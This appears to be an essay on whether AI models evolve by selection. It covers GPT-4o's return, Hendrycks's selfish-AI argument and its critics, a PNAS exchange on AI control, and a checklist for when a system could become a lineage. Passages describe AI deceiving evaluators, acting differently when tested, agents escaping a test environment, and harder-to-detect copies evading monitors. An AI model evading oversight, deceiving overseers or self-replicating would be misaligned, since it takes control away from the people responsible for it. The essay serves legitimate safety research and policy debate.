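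The descriptions also contain little information about how the models think. The wording of the documentation for about 30 percent of derived models indicates that a program wrote it, so siblings may resemble each other partly because they share that software. The family trees leave out closed models, including the most capable ones, and any open model whose developer did not record its parent. Lewontin's remaining condition, that offspring inherit their parents' success at leaving descendants, is plausible for these models but has not been tested directly.

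### The return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT service. Many users protested, including some who had become emotionally attached to the old model. Within days OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers.

Hendrycks (2023) predicted in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that people would become attached to AI systems that are charming or funny or that imitate dead relatives, and would be outraged at suggestions to destroy them. Such a system would be more likely to survive, even without wanting to. GPT-4o's return fits that account.

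GPT-4o's return is still weak evidence that selection favours models people love. The case is well known because the protest worked, and it would have to be compared with all the models that companies retired despite users' attachment to them. Some users also had practical reasons to want GPT-4o back, such as work routines they had built around it. OpenAI only restored access to an existing model, and selection would spread the traits users were attached to only if later models inherited them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

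### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. He defines selfish behaviour as anything that spreads an AI system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He expects selfish systems to spread if companies and armies have to adopt the most effective systems to keep up with their rivals.

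A company could tell one AI agent never to break the law and another never to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and competitors may copy it. A company is also more likely to keep using a system that runs so much of the business that switching it off would be costly.

Hendrycks argues that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", although developers choose which systems to build and keep, which might seem closer to breeding. He argues that competition restricts those choices, so a company that selects a less safe system in order to survive is acting on a pressure it did not choose.

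The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo natural selection. But his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from animals in the wild, where no one chooses which individuals reproduce. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding.

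Boudry and Friederich use a framework by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. They add some respects that matter for technology. Applied to current AI models, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Respect | Strongly Darwinian populations | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional random errors | Exact, unless someone changes the model |
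| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from unrelated models, through shared code and ideas |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own traits | Also the owner's prices, publicity and decisions |
| Guidance | None | Developers predict what will help and choose what to keep |

Boudry and Friederich consider guidance the most important difference. They also expect horizontal transfer to tangle AI lineages so much that selection has less effect. The Hugging Face data only partly support this, because merges were much rarer there than other ways of deriving a model. The data do not record ideas or training methods that developers copied from each other.

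Boudry and Friederich consider a system domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, current AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and could select AI weapons for lethality. AI systems would become feral if they began copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral systems competing for many generations could become dangerous, but they think intelligent ones might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

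OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users wanted it. Their affection for the model explains its return without any strategy on the model's part. Boudry and Friederich similarly consider it gratuitous to say that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate people by making the dogs cute, because it is enough to say that breeders like cute dogs. But the comparison with breeding has limits, because what users like in a model may not be good for them, and their demand is the kind of commercial pressure Hendrycks has in mind.

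Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete partly on their safety records, and to nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources under strict regulation. They concede that AI has more possible uses than a reactor and that engineers understand less about how it works. AI failures can also be harder for customers to recognise than a plane crash, and a user may prefer a confident wrong answer to an honest admission of uncertainty. If companies keep the models that users rate highly, they could select for false confidence without wanting it.

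This also limits Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception. They argue that an AI system would hide selfish motives from its evaluators only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first evolved. That is a good objection to stories about scheming AI, but selection can favour a misleading answer without any motive behind it, just as moths evolved deceptive wing patterns without intending to fool birds.

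### Whether control has to be perfect

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they are less confident that people can stay in the safe one. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main reason is that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in this way.

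Suppose that, in each generation, a monitoring system deletes 99 percent of ordinary unauthorised copies but only 90 percent of the copies of a variant that is harder to detect. Each copy of the variant is then ten times as likely to survive as an ordinary copy. If the variant starts as one copy in 1,000, it will be about as common as the ordinary type after three generations.

The variant will still die out if each survivor makes fewer than ten new copies, because deletions then outnumber replacements. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it stops every new variant from replacing its losses. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. But smallpox is the only human infectious disease ever eradicated, and Boudry cites this record in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette) to show how hard it is to get rid of things that evolve.

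Müller and colleagues also think that AI differs from livestock in what people select for. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow take control of its own breeding. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help them deceive people or avoid controls. But manipulation doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain. They therefore recommend complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. In the abstract, they also propose treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception gives them no advantage.

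### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". Müller and colleagues answered in the same journal, and Boudry continued the argument on his blog, in *What Does AI Want?*.

Their disagreement about timing depends on how much follows from the ability to copy. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in laboratory tests. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but they think it opens the way to an ecosystem scenario. But Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model that only copies its own file does not evolve, because exact copies don't vary.

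A reader commenting on Boudry's essay described a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Such an incident is evidence that people can lose control of an AI system, but an agent that escapes hasn't evolved unless it leaves modified descendants, some more successful than others.

Boudry agreed with Müller and colleagues that judging complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour is risky, but replied that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for systems that behave differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms evolved to do despite being far simpler than dogs.

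Boudry suggested that deception in AI comes from training rather than evolution. Müller and colleagues replied that deception, whatever its origin, gives a system leverage over people, which could help the system gain the ability to reproduce with heritable changes. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but he argues that deceiving people has no effect on a deployed model's future copying.

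That last claim can be tested. If a company keeps or discards models according to user ratings, their survival depends on what users believe about them. The feedback that Boudry says is missing would exist if misleading answers raised those ratings and later models inherited the tendency to give such answers. GPT-4o's return suggests that users' reactions can affect whether a company keeps a model, but no one has shown that deception played a part in its return.

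Part of the exchange concerned COVID-19 and has little bearing on whether selection is acting on AI today. In the original paper, Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that experts already knew the routes by which animal diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited them. Boudry doubted that anyone had identified all the routes, and noted that many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

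Müller and colleagues also appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks this principle leaves out the harm that precautions can do. He cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots. But he accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree less about policy than about how soon AI could begin to evolve by itself.

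### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

AI systems are separate from their users in all these arguments. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considers whether selection could come to act on a person and an AI device together. One earlier change of this kind produced complex cells, which began as a partnership between different microbes that eventually reproduced as one organism.

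Rainey argues that two conditions would be enough for humans and AI devices to begin such a transition. First, the devices and their users would keep adapting to each other in ways that affect how well they survive and reproduce. Second, parents would copy what their devices had learned to their children's devices. Some combinations of person and device would then leave more descendants than others, and those descendants would inherit both the person's genes and what the device had learned. People could start this by changing their habits, without any genetic change.

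The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists growing dependence on AI among the early signs that humans and AI might merge into one evolutionary individual. Dependence alone would not be enough, because people also depend on electricity without forming a unit of selection with power stations. Children do not normally inherit their parents' AI systems, and millions of people share the same few models, so human-AI partnerships differ too little for selection to have much to act on. Even if families began to pass on AI devices, selection on these partnerships would be no faster than selection on humans, however quickly the AI learned.

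### Measuring evolvability

If the danger lies in a change from bred to self-spreading AI, regulators need some way to tell when it is happening. Rana and Singh, in a July 2026 letter to PNAS, propose assessing whether an AI system and the software around it contain a complete evolutionary loop. An assessor would look for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
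- Prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Rewards, test scores, user engagement or sales affect which versions survive.
- The system can act on its environment, for example through a web browser or cloud services.

Developers modify ordinary models on Hugging Face and select among the descendants, which inherit the original model's parameters. These models cannot create descendants by themselves. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine come closer to doing so, since they modify copies of their own code and pass on the changes, but a program written by the researchers still selects the parents and determines which agents enter the archive.

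Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its prompts, memories and tools. They would also make release conditional on rules such as a ban on the system deploying itself without supervision. They write that the question for regulators becomes "Can this system become a lineage?" The letter gives no numerical scale or threshold for the five properties. Its rules are closer to a list of forbidden abilities than to a measurement, but the ancestry records would supply data on closed models that outside researchers currently lack.

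### Evidence that would separate selection from design

Ancestry records would help researchers find out whether selection is shaping how AI systems think, provided they also measured the models' behaviour. Take the habit of giving a confident answer instead of admitting uncertainty. If confident models became more common, several observations could help to explain why:

| Observation | More likely if developers are responsible | More likely if selection is responsible |
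|---|---|---|
| How the habit spreads | Developers add it to models from many lineages | Models that already have it leave more descendants |
| What developers intended | They wanted more confident models | They didn't want the habit, or hadn't noticed it |
| What happens when people stop favouring confident models | The habit keeps spreading as long as developers add it | The habit stops spreading |

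None of these would be conclusive alone. Confident models might leave more descendants because a famous company made them, so researchers would have to compare models with similar owners, prices and abilities. Developers who train a model on users' ratings may also make it more confident unintentionally, through gradient descent rather than competition between models. Similar training text could make unrelated models more confident too.

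An experiment could separate these causes more cleanly. Researchers could start with several identical populations, each made up of 100 slightly different models. In half of them, they would copy the ten models that users rated highest in each round, and in the other half, ten models chosen at random. They would modify all the copies in the same way and never train them on the ratings. If the models became more confident only in the populations where the highest-rated ones were copied, selection would be the cause.
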